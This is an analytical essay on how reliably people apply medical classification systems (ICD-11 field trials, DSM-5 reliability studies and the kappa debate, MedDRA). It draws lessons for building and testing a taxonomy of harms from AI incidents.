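*Field testing a new ICD coding system* (Eastwood, Southern and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with 2,896 inpatient charts from three Calgary hospitals. The hospitals' coders had already coded the charts in ICD-10-CA, the Canadian version of ICD-10. Six coders coded them again in a 2018 draft of ICD-11 without seeing the earlier codes. To provide a reference standard, six nurses separately read the charts and recorded which of 51 conditions each patient had, along with up to three harms from medical care.

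Eastwood, Southern and colleagues reported in *Training Coding Specialists for the Future* (2018) that coders still disagreed after 20 hours of classes and 40 hours of practice. In test scenarios, agreement on the patient's main condition averaged 0.65 and fell as low as 0.33. When pairs of coders then worked on the same real charts, kappa was 0.50 after 40 charts. The team discussed the differences, consulted experts and kept training, and kappa was 0.88 after 60 charts.

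That final score probably overstates how well the coders agreed. It covers only the main condition, and only its parent category, so a coder who chose "myocardial infarction" and another who chose a specific type of infarction counted as agreeing. The team also stopped testing once kappa had passed 0.80, which favours scores that are high by chance. Even if all 60 charts contributed to the figure, the approximation used earlier gives an interval from about 0.80 to 0.96. The coders then worked independently for months, and a test from the start of the project can't show whether they kept agreeing.

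Eastwood and colleagues compared the ICD-10-CA and ICD-11 codes for 2,018 main conditions. The codes matched completely for 69.5 per cent, partly for 16.8 per cent and not at all for 13.7 per cent. They add the complete and partial matches and report 86.3 per cent. Some of the partial matches are generous, such as one that pairs "other specified gastritis" in ICD-11 with an *E. coli* infection in ICD-10-CA.

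It is also unclear how many of the mismatches the new edition caused, because different people did the coding each time and the team had no measure of agreement under ICD-10-CA. If two coders using ICD-10-CA would have disagreed about one main condition in ten anyway, most of the 13.7 per cent might be unrelated to ICD-11. Dual coding by people therefore needs at least two coders under each edition. An incident database will have the same problem if one volunteer recodes incidents that another coded earlier.

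As the coders gained practice, their average time per chart fell from 23.6 to 9.9 minutes. The hospitals expect a chart in ICD-10-CA to take about 15.6 minutes. Part of the improvement came from easier charts, because the coders worked through the hospitals one after another and the last two had patients who were less acutely ill.

Harm from medical care was much harder to code. At the first hospital, the coders caught only 31.3 per cent of the harms the nurses found. Neither group received definitions of the individual harms. The coders relied on the rules of ICD-10-CA and the nurses on their clinical knowledge, so the two groups may have been looking for different things.

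The six coders reported duplicate codes, missing codes and trouble finding the right one among about 17,000, compared with 12,420 in ICD-10-CA. WHO was still changing the codes and rules while the coders were learning them. Eastwood, Southern and colleagues interviewed the coders for *Experiences with Coding using ICD-11* (2018) and found that their greatest frustration was the lack of guidelines. WHO used the team's feedback to add missing codes, improve definitions and write guidance on coding harms, which was possible because the trial took place before the official release.

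### China's national pilot

China tested ICD-11 on a much larger scale. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 56 hospitals used it for two months and coded 3.7 million diagnoses for 873,425 patients. The agreement figures, however, come from an online exam that participants took after a two-day course. The exam included 25 short case summaries and diagnostic statements to code. The researchers picked one participant at random from each of 58 hospitals, so that colleagues with shared habits would not count as independent coders. Two experienced coders at the hospital that ran the training set the correct answers, and a third settled their disagreements.

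| Exam cases | Main code correct | All codes correct | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 92.2% | 82.9% | 0.792 |
| 7 that need no combination of codes | 93.7% | 91.4% | 0.852 |
| 18 that need a combination | 91.6% | 79.1% | 0.761 |

An alpha of 0.79 after two days of training is a good result, but the conditions were favourable. The trainers chose the cases, each case presented a diagnosis ready for coding, and the participants worked at leading hospitals. The published interval for alpha, 0.788 to 0.796, also overstates the precision of the result. The proportion of coders who got a case entirely right ranged from 15.5 per cent to 100 per cent, so a different set of 25 cases could easily have produced an alpha well outside that interval.

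Some coders agreed on wrong answers. For "gastritis due to IgA vasculitis", nine of the 58 coders entered the code for gastritis but left out the required code for the vasculitis that caused it. Those nine count as agreeing perfectly with one another when alpha is calculated.

Agreement was far lower in a Korean trial that Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) summarise in *ICD-11 and diabetes*. Coders agreed on 34.2 per cent of the ICD-11 codes across 172 cases with 815 lines to code. Only the Chinese figure is corrected for chance, but that explains little of the gap, because two people choosing among thousands of codes will rarely agree by luck. Zhou and colleagues point to differences in the coders' experience and training. The cases may also have mattered, since the Korean ones averaged nearly five lines to code, while the Chinese exam presented one short problem at a time. A team that tests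 an AI harm codebook on tidy summaries should expect lower agreement on the news reports and court filings its coders will read.

### Agreement at different levels of detail

Coders usually agree more on broad categories than on specific ones. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Eisele in which reliability was 0.672 for the first four characters of each code and 0.251 for the full code. According to *Large language models as medical code selectors*, Wockenfuss and colleagues found poor agreement among primary care doctors using ICD-10, especially on four-digit codes.

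Part of this difference is automatic, because two coders who choose the same specific code have also chosen the same parent category. Merging categories can therefore never lower raw agreement, though it can lower kappa because chance agreement rises too. A taxonomy with a single category would produce perfect agreement but couldn't distinguish one case from another. Better agreement on broad categories is thus no evidence that their definitions are clearer.

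In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* (2008), Misset, Nakache and colleagues had two outside doctors recode 100 French intensive care records that the treating doctors had already coded in ICD-10. All three doctors chose the same code only 18 per cent of the time, and kappa was 0.26 overall. Kappa between pairs of doctors ranged from 0.25 to 0.42 for acute respiratory failure, the most common specific code, and from 0.69 to 0.77 for septicaemia when all its specific codes were merged.

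Those are different diseases, though, so detail may not explain the whole gap. The two outside doctors reached 0.82 on the specific code for unspecified coma, which is easy to recognize. One outside doctor averaged 5.5 codes per patient and the other 4.3, so some of the disagreement was about whether to record a condition. AI incident coders also have to decide how many harms to record whenever they can tick several.

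A Swiss study suggests that a category's having a recognisable name can matter more for coder agreement than its breadth. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses* (Wallnöfer, Burgstaller and colleagues, 2024), two doctors coded 26,980 lines of notes into 105 categories based on ICD-10. Kappa was at least 0.81 for 69 of the categories and between 0.61 and 0.80 for another 28. The list mixed narrow diseases, whole chapters and residual categories, so they can be compared within one study.

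| Category | Breadth | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Disorders of blood fats | One ICD-10 category | 0.985 |
| Primary hypertension | One ICD-10 category | 0.972 |
| Back problems | Group of categories | 0.932 |
| Eye diseases | Whole chapter | 0.900 |
| Other circulatory diseases | Residual | 0.848 |
| Other respiratory diseases | Residual | 0.751 |
| Other musculoskeletal diseases | Residual | 0.743 |
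| Soft tissue disorders | Group of categories | 0.734 |

High blood pressure is a much narrower category than eye disease, but the coders agreed on it more often. A doctor who means hypertension will usually write "hypertension" or a familiar synonym, which leaves the coder little to decide. Before a coder can use "other musculoskeletal diseases", they have to rule out all the named musculoskeletal categories, so uncertainty about any of those also affects the residual category. "Soft tissue disorders" scored lowest in the table even though it is a named category, perhaps because these disorders are hard to distinguish from other muscle and joint problems.

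Wallnöfer and colleagues had also made their list easier to use before the main study. They tried an initial 115 categories on a tenth of the notes, then merged or removed those that were redundant or never occurred. They report that rare categories still had lower agreement. But their claim that the 20 rarest all had a kappa of 0.60 or less can't be right, because by their own count only eight of the 105 categories fell below 0.61.

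The coders disagreed most often about whether a line contained a diagnosis. They put 56 per cent of the lines under "no diagnosis" and disagreed about that label on about 7 per cent, or roughly 1,900 lines. They disagreed on less than 2 per cent for every other category. Deciding what counts as an AI incident is a similar first step.

Agreement also depends on what coders have to judge. Paleczny, Osagie and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and reliability International Classification of Diseases-10 codes*, reviewed 27 studies of injury codes. The mean kappa was 0.672, but it ranged from 0.48 for self-harm to 0.93 for transport and pedestrian injuries. The averages give equal weight to studies of very different sizes, and only two studies covered transport injuries, so the exact values matter less than the gap between them. Coders can usually tell from a record that a car hit someone, but to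 code self-harm they have to judge what the patient intended. For the same reason, coders using an AI taxonomy are likely to agree more on "financial loss" than on "manipulation."

A change of edition can break a trend even in broad categories. In the German study *Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate with the 11th Revision*, 200 death certificates received 983 codes under ICD-10 and 1,292 under ICD-11. The share of codes from the circulatory diseases chapter fell from 34 to 28 per cent, while the nervous system chapter, where ICD-11 puts strokes, grew. Even if coders agree perfectly on which chapter a stroke belongs to, moving strokes between chapters can still break the trend in both.

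A database can store the specific category and publish counts at the level where coders agree well enough. Its maintainers need to test agreement at every level to find that one.

### Combining codes

ICD-11 lets coders combine codes to describe a case in great detail. Mabon, Steinum and Chute (2022), in *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11*, give the example of a patient who trips over a loose rug at home and breaks a hip. The coder starts with a code for the type of hip fracture and adds three more to record that it was on the right side, ran straight across the bone and did not break the skin. A fifth code records the fall, and two others record the rug and the home. With these seven codes, a researcher can count falls over rugs at home even though WHO never created a category for them. The Canadian coders liked this feature because it let them describe more fully what happened to a patient.

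Every added code gives coders another chance to disagree. If two coders match on each of the seven codes 95 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce the same full description in 70 per cent of cases (0.95⁷). If they match on each code 90 per cent of the time, the figure drops to 48 per cent. The Chinese exam shows a milder form of this effect. Coders found the right main code almost as often when a case needed a combination of codes as when it did not, but they were much less likely to get the whole answer right.

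Two thirds of the combination errors in the exam were missing codes, and most of the rest were wrong codes. Ignoring the order of the codes raised alpha only slightly, from 0.792 to 0.799. In one of the hardest cases, coders had to link hearing loss to the drug that caused it and to the way the harm came about. Of the 58 coders, 47 coded the hearing loss correctly, but only 30 got the full answer right.

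In 2022, ICD-11's tables of equivalents still omitted some duplicate code combinations. Mabon and colleagues found that WHO's coding tool could lead coders to link type 2 diabetes to either "diabetic retinopathy" or "retinopathy, unspecified", depending on how they searched. Both combinations mean that a diabetic patient has damaged retinas, but anyone counting the code for diabetic retinopathy will miss the patients coded the second way.

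Ready-made code combinations leave coders fewer decisions. A search for "left breast cancer" in WHO's tool returns the cancer code with the code for "left" already attached, and the Chinese hospitals asked for more of these combinations. For an AI harm taxonomy, a few required questions would probably work better than a long menu of optional details. If coders add "child affected" only when they think of it, a rise in that count may just mean they have become more diligent. A required question about the victim's age group, with "unknown" as an answer, makes omissions visible.

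### Which disagreements a better taxonomy can fix

Coders may disagree because the record is incomplete, a rule is unclear, they don't know the tool well, or one of them makes a mistake. None of the trials measured how much each cause contributes, but their designs give some indication.

Coders put most weight on the medical record. In the Portuguese survey *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, 98 per cent rated medical records 4 or 5 out of 5 for their effect on coding quality. More than 90 per cent gave the same ratings to training and experience, while opinions on the classification system varied more. Coders may prefer to blame records that other people wrote. In the French study, though, the two outside doctors, who had only the written record, mostly agreed better with each other than with the doctor who had treated the patient. Their kappa for acute respiratory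 failure was still only 0.42, so even coders with identical information disagreed a good deal.

A taxonomy determines which facts coders need, and those facts may not have been recorded. Zhou and colleagues report that at a hospital in West China, about 41 per cent of ICD-11 codes required a combination, and the medical records often lacked the necessary detail. The designers of an AI harm taxonomy can avoid some of this problem by checking a sample of reports before adding a distinction. If few reports record whether a victim's distress lasted a week or a year, coders will have to guess when they use a category that depends on duration.

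Unclear rules are the problem that better definitions can fix most directly. One example is the missing definitions of harm in the Canadian trial. Another comes from a Chinese exam question about dementia caused by late-onset Alzheimer's disease. Coders normally should not add a second code for something the first already includes, but ICD-11 makes an exception here and requires a separate code for Alzheimer's disease. Thirty-one per cent of the coders left it out. More training might teach coders the exception, but if it were removed, they would not have to remember it.

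Problems with the tool need better software and more practice. The coders who omitted the vasculitis code may have stopped because the software displayed an exact match for the whole phrase, which made the task look finished. AIHW's *ICD-11 MMS Field testing for morbidity* describes a 2018 trial in which 22 experienced Australian coders recoded 80 diagnostic statements that had produced low agreement in an earlier round. WHO had since improved the search function and the classification, and the coders attended a one-day workshop. They made 62 per cent fewer errors. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes, and some improvement was likely anyway, because statements picked for unusually poor results tend to produce better results the next time.

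Coders will make slips under any taxonomy. In the seven simplest cases in the Chinese exam, coders had all the information they needed and no codes to combine, but they still got 8.6 per cent of the answers wrong. That figure is a rough estimate of how common slips are, and probably an overestimate, because some of the errors must have come from inexperience. Having a second person code the same records will catch many slips.

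A team can find out which problem it has by asking an adjudicator to record the reason for each disagreement. The adjudicators need testing too. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, raters judging whether existing codes were accurate agreed only 69 per cent of the time (kappa 0.52). If two adjudicators can't agree on the right code after reading the same report and definition, retraining the original coders is unlikely to help, and the team should rewrite the definition.

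## The DSM field trials: how study design changes measured agreement

Most coders in the ICD-11 trials worked from records that other people had written. Psychiatrists have to gather their own evidence by interviewing the patient, and two psychiatrists may hear different things. Researchers have tested the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) both with and without this source of disagreement. The results differ so much that the same definition of a diagnosis can look reliable in one study and doubtful in the next.

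### Why DSM-III introduced explicit criteria

Around 1970, researchers on the US–UK Diagnostic Project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) describes this finding as part of a pattern of poor agreement going back to the 1950s. Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss re-analysed the earlier studies in 1974 and found kappa values of 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety disorders and 0.41 for mood disorders.

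Spitzer went on to lead the third edition, DSM-III, which came out in 1980 and replaced loose descriptions with explicit criteria. For many disorders, the clinician goes through a list of symptoms and makes the diagnosis if the patient has enough of them. The threshold for depression is five symptoms. *The Future DSM* (Aftab, 2026) quotes Spitzer's explanation that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much."

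Clinicians tested the new DSM criteria on patients in ordinary clinics. For about two thirds of the patients, a second clinician held a separate interview. For the rest, both clinicians rated the same interview. With separate interviews, the overall kappa was 0.66 for most disorders other than personality disorders. Psychiatrists largely considered the problem of diagnostic agreement solved, and Boberg and colleagues note that few researchers later checked agreement in everyday practice.

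### How the DSM-5 trials worked

The association tested the fifth edition in 2010 and 2011 at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada, seven for adults and four for children. Clarke, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*, explain that the trials were designed to keep the standard error of each kappa below 0.1 at each centre. A central team ran the trials and analysed the results, so the experts who had written the new definitions did not evaluate their own work.

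Rare disorders made the target of 28 cases hard to reach. If 5 per cent of a clinic's patients have a disorder, a simple random sample needs about 560 patients to include that many cases. The researchers instead used stratified sampling, dividing patients into groups and sampling from each. Staff filled in a screening form for every consecutive patient and grouped patients by their existing DSM-IV diagnosis, or by suggestive symptoms for disorders not in DSM-IV. Patients who fitted several groups went into the rarest, and those who fitted none went into an "other diagnosis" group. The centres aimed for 50 patients per group, enough to meet the target whatever the disorder's true frequency.

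To correct for the enriched sample, the researchers weighted each group by its share of the clinic's patients. The resulting kappas describe agreement across the clinic's usual patient mix. A team testing a rare category in an incident database could do the same if it recorded how it selected the incidents.

Two randomly assigned clinicians then interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The researchers chose an interval long enough to keep the two judgements independent but short enough that few patients would fall ill or recover in between. The clinicians interviewed as they normally would and afterwards went through the criteria on a computer checklist. They had received only the training that would be available to any clinician once the manual was published. In total, 279 clinicians took part, and more than 86 per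 cent of the 2,246 patients had both interviews.

### What the DSM-5 trials found

The centres had planned 60 tests, each of one diagnosis at one centre. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) considered 39 of the resulting kappas precise enough to interpret. Their threshold was fairly lenient, because it allowed 95 per cent intervals up to 0.5 wide, while a standard error of 0.1 implies a width of about 0.4.

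| Diagnosis | Kappa at each centre | Overall kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.66, 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.63, 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 0.76, 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.58 |
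| Schizophrenia | 0.50, 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.27, 0.25, 0.42, 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.19, −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

These kappas are easier to understand as probabilities. If both clinicians diagnose a disorder in the same proportion of patients, π, the chance that the second will confirm the first's diagnosis is π + κ(1 − π). In Houston, clinicians diagnosed PTSD in 42 per cent of patients with a kappa of 0.69, so a second clinician would confirm the diagnosis about 82 per cent of the time. They diagnosed major depression in 36 per cent of patients with a kappa of 0.25, which gives a 52 per cent chance of confirmation. For generalised anxiety disorder at the University of Pennsylvania, the chance of confirmation is 36 per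 cent.

The share of patients given a diagnosis can stay the same even when clinicians disagree about which patients have the disorder. In San Antonio, 28 per cent of patients were diagnosed with bipolar I disorder under the old edition and 28 per cent under the new one, but kappa was only 0.27. By the same formula, a second clinician would have confirmed fewer than half of the diagnoses.

Results also varied so much between centres that some overall kappas are not close to the kappa at any centre. Mild neurocognitive disorder, a noticeable decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia, had a kappa of 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Patients' average age was 48 at the Mayo Clinic and 74 at UCLA, where mild decline may have been harder to tell from normal ageing. Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for children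 with persistent irritability and frequent rages, had a kappa of 0.49 at a centre with many inpatients and kappas of 0.06 and 0.11 at two others. Regier and colleagues suggest that clinicians recognise the disorder more reliably when it is severe. Coders might likewise agree about psychological harm in detailed court filings but not in short news reports.

Clinicians' agreement on major depression was low partly because its definition covers very different patients. It requires five symptoms out of nine, so two people can qualify while sharing only one symptom.

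The other difficulty is that many patients have several disorders. Regier and colleagues imagine one clinician finding that a patient meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety, while another thinks PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They will agree well on PTSD and poorly on the other disorders, which is close to what happened in Houston.

### Same interview or separate interviews

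The DSM-5 trials reported much lower kappas than those Boberg and colleagues list for DSM-III: 0.46 compared with 0.81 for schizophrenia, and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder compared with 0.72 for anxiety disorders. But the new manual's wording can't explain the low scores for depression and generalised anxiety. The definition of major depression had not changed since DSM-IV. For generalised anxiety, researchers scored patients under both the old and the proposed criteria, and the choice made little difference to kappa.

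However, the trials' design had changed a great deal. The anxiety figures also cover different diagnoses, because the DSM-III trials grouped several anxiety disorders together.

| | DSM-III | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Ordinary clinic patients | Selected patients in specialist settings | Consecutive clinic patients, sampled by group |
| Interview | Ordinary | Structured research interview | Ordinary, then a checklist |
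| Second clinician | Separate interview for about two thirds, same interview for the rest | Often watched a video of the first interview | Always held a separate interview |

A clinician who watches a video of an interview hears the same questions and answers as the interviewer. In a second interview, the patient may mention hearing voices for the first time, or the clinician may ask about drinking when the first clinician did not. Trials that rely on a shared interview can't measure these sources of error, as Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Moving Toward DSM-5*. The DSM-IV researchers also mostly studied patients with a single clear disorder, and they mainly wanted to see how the new criteria would change the number of diagnoses.

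In *Method Matters*, Chmielewski and colleagues (2015) directly compared two ways of measuring agreement between clinicians who diagnosed psychiatric patients using DSM-IV criteria and a structured interview. The average kappa was 0.80 when the second clinician listened to a recording of the first interview (49 patients) and 0.47 when the second clinician interviewed the patient again (218 patients). The criteria and the type of interview were the same, so neither can explain the gap.

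Some patients might have changed between interviews, but their own symptom reports stayed stable, and changes in those reports did not correspond to changes in diagnosis. Most of the gap therefore probably came from differences in how the clinicians conducted the interviews and in what patients told them. The recording method can also make agreement look better than it is, because the second clinician cannot ask a question that the first one skipped.

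WHO's main field study of ICD-11 diagnoses for adult mental disorders used the shared method. In *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses of high-burden mental disorders* (Reed et al., 2018), two clinicians assessed each patient together and then diagnosed separately. Across 1,806 patients in 13 countries, kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. These scores are mostly higher than the DSM-5 ones, but they don't show that ICD-11 has clearer definitions, because both clinicians worked from the same information. The researchers chose this method to test whether clinicians would then apply the guidelines the same way.

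Shared evidence doesn't guarantee agreement either. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases, choosing from 30 ICD-10 diagnoses. Each doctor received two of nine cases, and everyone assigned to a case read the same text. Agreement was only 0.48 (Krippendorff's alpha), and psychiatrists did not do significantly better than trainees.

Agreement varied widely between cases. In one, 94 per cent of the doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. In another, 41 per cent chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37 per cent chose the reference diagnosis, schizophrenia. ICD-10 ranks schizophrenia above obsessive-compulsive disorder when a patient has symptoms of both, but many doctors seem to have gone by the most striking symptoms. The researchers had not told them to work through the criteria, so the result reflects doctors' habits more than the clarity of the criteria.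 The choice of cases also lowered alpha, because four of the nine involved schizophrenia or a related disorder.

Readers therefore can't interpret a kappa without knowing how the researchers obtained it. For an AI harm taxonomy, the most important details are how the team chose the incidents, whether the coders saw the same evidence, how much training they had and how fine the categories were. Giving two coders the same folder of news reports is like having two clinicians watch the same video. This tests the definitions well, but if coders normally find the reports themselves, it leaves out disagreement that comes from the search. To include that disagreement, the team would have to give both coders only the name of the incident. Running both tests would show whether the definitions or the evidence gathering needs more work.

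### The dispute over how much agreement is enough

In January 2012, a year before the full results came out, the researchers behind the DSM-5 trials published *DSM-5: How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?* (Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues, 2012). They wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 "cause for celebration". They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. They supported these standards with studies from other fields of medicine in which doctors examined the same patients twice. Kappa was 0.36 to 0.60 for judging anaemia from the inner eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for children's skin infections and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examinations.

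In *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), Spitzer, Williams and Endicott objected that agreement had counted as good only above 0.7 in the DSM-III trials, and as poor below 0.4 on Fleiss's widely used scale. In their view, DSM-III's kappa of 0.66 from separate interviews showed that clinicians in ordinary practice could reach at least 0.6. They also noted that the researchers who had studied skin infections described their own result as "poor", which makes it an odd benchmark for acceptable agreement.

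The DSM-5 team's published reply criticised the 0.66 figure from the DSM-III trials. Clinicians had chosen which patients to assess, and the organisers had trusted them to report every result and not to confer. Both weaknesses tend to raise kappa. Only three diagnostic groups seem to have had 25 or more cases, and four diagnoses with a perfect kappa of 1.00 had three cases or fewer. The DSM-III researchers had published no confidence intervals. The criticism about patient selection is less certain, because Regier and colleagues later described DSM-III's sampling as random.

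Even the DSM-III kappas differ between sources. The reply gives 0.59 for mood disorders, while Boberg and colleagues, citing the manual, give 0.83. Their overall kappa is 0.72 rather than 0.66. Pooling patients who had one interview with patients who had two could produce such differences.

Other critics suspected that the DSM-5 team had lowered the standard to suit its results. One, writing in Psychiatric Times, called the proposal "a drastic lowering of the bar" and a return to the days before DSM-III. *How Reliable is the DSM-5?*, published by Mad in America, a website that campaigns against mainstream psychiatry, makes a similar charge. The timing lends the charge some support but doesn't prove it. The last interviews took place in October 2011, and the association's newspaper, Psychiatric News, reported that researchers were still analysing the data when the article appeared. Publishing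 the standards before collecting any data would have removed the suspicion.

Spitzer and colleagues have the better case on what counts as acceptable. At a kappa of 0.20, a second clinician would reject most diagnoses of generalised anxiety disorder, so one interview is a poor basis for treatment. Regier and colleagues partly conceded the point by labelling the range from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" instead of "acceptable", and by writing that a single assessment may not be enough for some diagnoses with a kappa below 0.60. But the DSM-5 team was right that the older figures could not show whether agreement had fallen. Neither side's labels determined which diagnoses went into the manual. The association had said from the start that the trials would only inform its decisions. It left out mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, which clinicians could not reliably tell apart from depression and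 anxiety, but included disruptive mood dysregulation disorder despite an overall kappa of 0.25.

### How tighter criteria can narrow a category

A team can usually raise kappa by choosing a criterion that is easy to check. Suppose an AI codebook counts psychological harm from a chatbot only if a clinician has diagnosed a disorder. Coders would rarely disagree, because they would only need to look for a diagnosis in the report. But the category would miss everyone who was harmed and never saw a clinician, and the count would rise if therapy became cheaper, even if chatbots did no more harm.

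The revised autism diagnosis shows how patients can leave a category when its requirements change. DSM-5 merged several older diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder and required both difficulties with social communication and repetitive or fixated behaviour. At Stanford, 26 per cent of the patients had one of the old diagnoses, but only 19 per cent had the new one. Many of those who no longer qualified were given another new diagnosis, social communication disorder, and the two new diagnoses together covered 24 per cent of patients. At the other centre, in Massachusetts, the share with an autism diagnosis hardly changed, from 23 to 24 per cent. Clinicians agreed well on the new autism diagnosis, but the researchers published no kappa for the old ones, so the trials can't show whether the stricter requirements improved agreement.

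Kraemer and colleagues argued in 2012 that a new edition shouldn't have to reproduce the old edition's case counts, because that would also reproduce its errors. If the old criteria missed real cases, better criteria should find more. The argument is sound, but a higher count may also mean that the new criteria include people who don't have the disorder. Agreement between clinicians can't show which has happened, so a team needs other evidence, such as how patients fare over time or an expert panel's review of the cases whose diagnosis changed.

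Rules about how many categories to record involve the same trade-off. DSM-III ranked disorders in a strict hierarchy, so a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or major depression ruled out lower-ranked ones such as generalised anxiety or panic disorder. This spared clinicians many decisions on which they might have disagreed, but it also hid much of what was wrong with patients, as a large American population survey showed soon afterwards. Later editions dropped many of the exclusions. An instruction to record only the most serious harm in each AI incident would similarly spare coders decisions on which they might disagree, but hide the incident's other harms.

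Broadening a category can also raise agreement, and Regier and colleagues point out that clinicians agreed well on several of the merged diagnoses. But broadening doesn't always work, since clinicians agreed poorly on major depression, which is a very broad category.

Criteria that are too narrow tend to push cases into the residual categories. Aftab, a practising psychiatrist, reports that clinicians often use "unspecified" diagnoses because the official criteria are conservative and many distressed patients fall just short of them or fit no category. Readers can learn little about these patients from a high kappa for the named categories. A team testing an AI harm taxonomy should therefore publish the share of incidents in its residual categories alongside its kappas, so that readers can see whether agreement improved because difficult cases were put in those categories.

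### Plans for the next DSM

The American Psychiatric Association set up a committee in 2024 to plan the DSM's future. On 28 January 2026 the association published five papers by the committee's members, summarised in its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). The papers propose a four-part assessment covering the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. They also suggest changing "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific". By May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) described the new name as settled.

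The next manual will be an online "living document" that the association can update more easily, according to a report carried by WBHM (2026). The association has not set a strict timetable. Aftab says the committee wants regular cycles of improvement instead of occasional large revisions. Corrections would reach clinicians sooner, but each one could break the continuity of trend data, which is why WHO saves its larger ICD-11 changes for every fifth year. Researchers would need to record which dated version of a definition they used, since "DSM criteria" alone would no longer identify it.

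Clinicians could also choose how specific to be, diagnosing only "psychosis" when they have little information and naming the disorder when they have more. This would spare them from guessing, but counts of specific disorders could then rise simply because clinicians had collected better information. The committee expects to use existing "unspecified" codes for the broad diagnoses, which could make ICD-11's distinction between "other" and "unspecified" cases less clear.

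Aftab would like the DSM to summarise the evidence for each diagnosis, including how well clinicians agree on it, because the current format makes every diagnosis look equally well established. For major depression, the summary would have to include whether the clinicians assessed the same interview or each conducted their own.

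## Coding harm from medical care: MedDRA, severity scales and ICD-11's three-part model

When a patient gets worse during treatment, the cause may be the illness, the treatment or both. People who record harm from medical care therefore have to judge what the care contributed as well as what happened to the patient, just as AI incident coders have to judge what the system contributed. Medicine divides this work among several systems. Drug companies and regulators name the event using the MedDRA vocabulary, hospitals grade its severity on separate scales, and ICD-11 has codes that link a harm to the care that caused it.

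### MedDRA's five levels

MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, belongs to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common standards. Regulators that use it include the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to ICH's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), before MedDRA's first release in 1999, companies often used the ICD to code a drug's clinical trials and another vocabulary to code reports received after its launch, which made the two hard to compare.

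The table below uses the term counts in ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) and follows one of that version's new terms up the hierarchy.

| Level | Number of terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | 27 | Infections and infestations |
| High level group term | 337 | Viral infectious disorders |
| High level term | 1,737 | Coronavirus infections |
| Preferred term | 25,592 | COVID-19 |
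| Lowest level term | 85,668 | COVID-19 rebound |

A coder reads the reporter's words and picks one lowest level term from MedDRA for each event. Many of these terms are synonyms for a preferred term one level up, so "joint inflammation" is grouped under "arthritis". Software can then fill in the four higher levels, because MedDRA's maintainers have already assigned every term its place in the hierarchy.

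A preferred term can belong to several organ classes, but standard summary tables count it only in its primary class, which is usually the one for the affected part of the body. Infections, tumours and congenital conditions each have their own primary class instead, so that analysts see all events of each type together. No arrangement suits every study. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) describes an HIV trial whose researchers changed 23 per cent of the primary classes to fit the trial's aims.

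MedDRA leaves out the patient's age and sex, and it leaves out severity except where severity distinguishes one condition from another. Mild and severe nausea therefore get the same code, so a dispute over severity can't change the number of nausea reports. Companies record the severity in another field.

### Twice-yearly editions and retired terms

A new English edition of MedDRA comes out every 1 March and 1 September. SCDM's *Medical Coding Dictionary Management Maintenance* (2024), a guide for clinical trial data managers, reports that this twice-yearly schedule began after version 4.0, which was released in June 2001. Users had complained about having to recode and reanalyse their data after each update.

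Anyone who uses MedDRA can request a change. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025), written by three members of the organisation that maintains MedDRA, describes how the organisation's medical officers check each request against MedDRA's rules and medical standards. For version 25.1, they processed 1,083 requests, approved 871, rejected 210 and postponed two. They publish the reasons for approvals and rejections, and an online tool lists the differences between any two versions.

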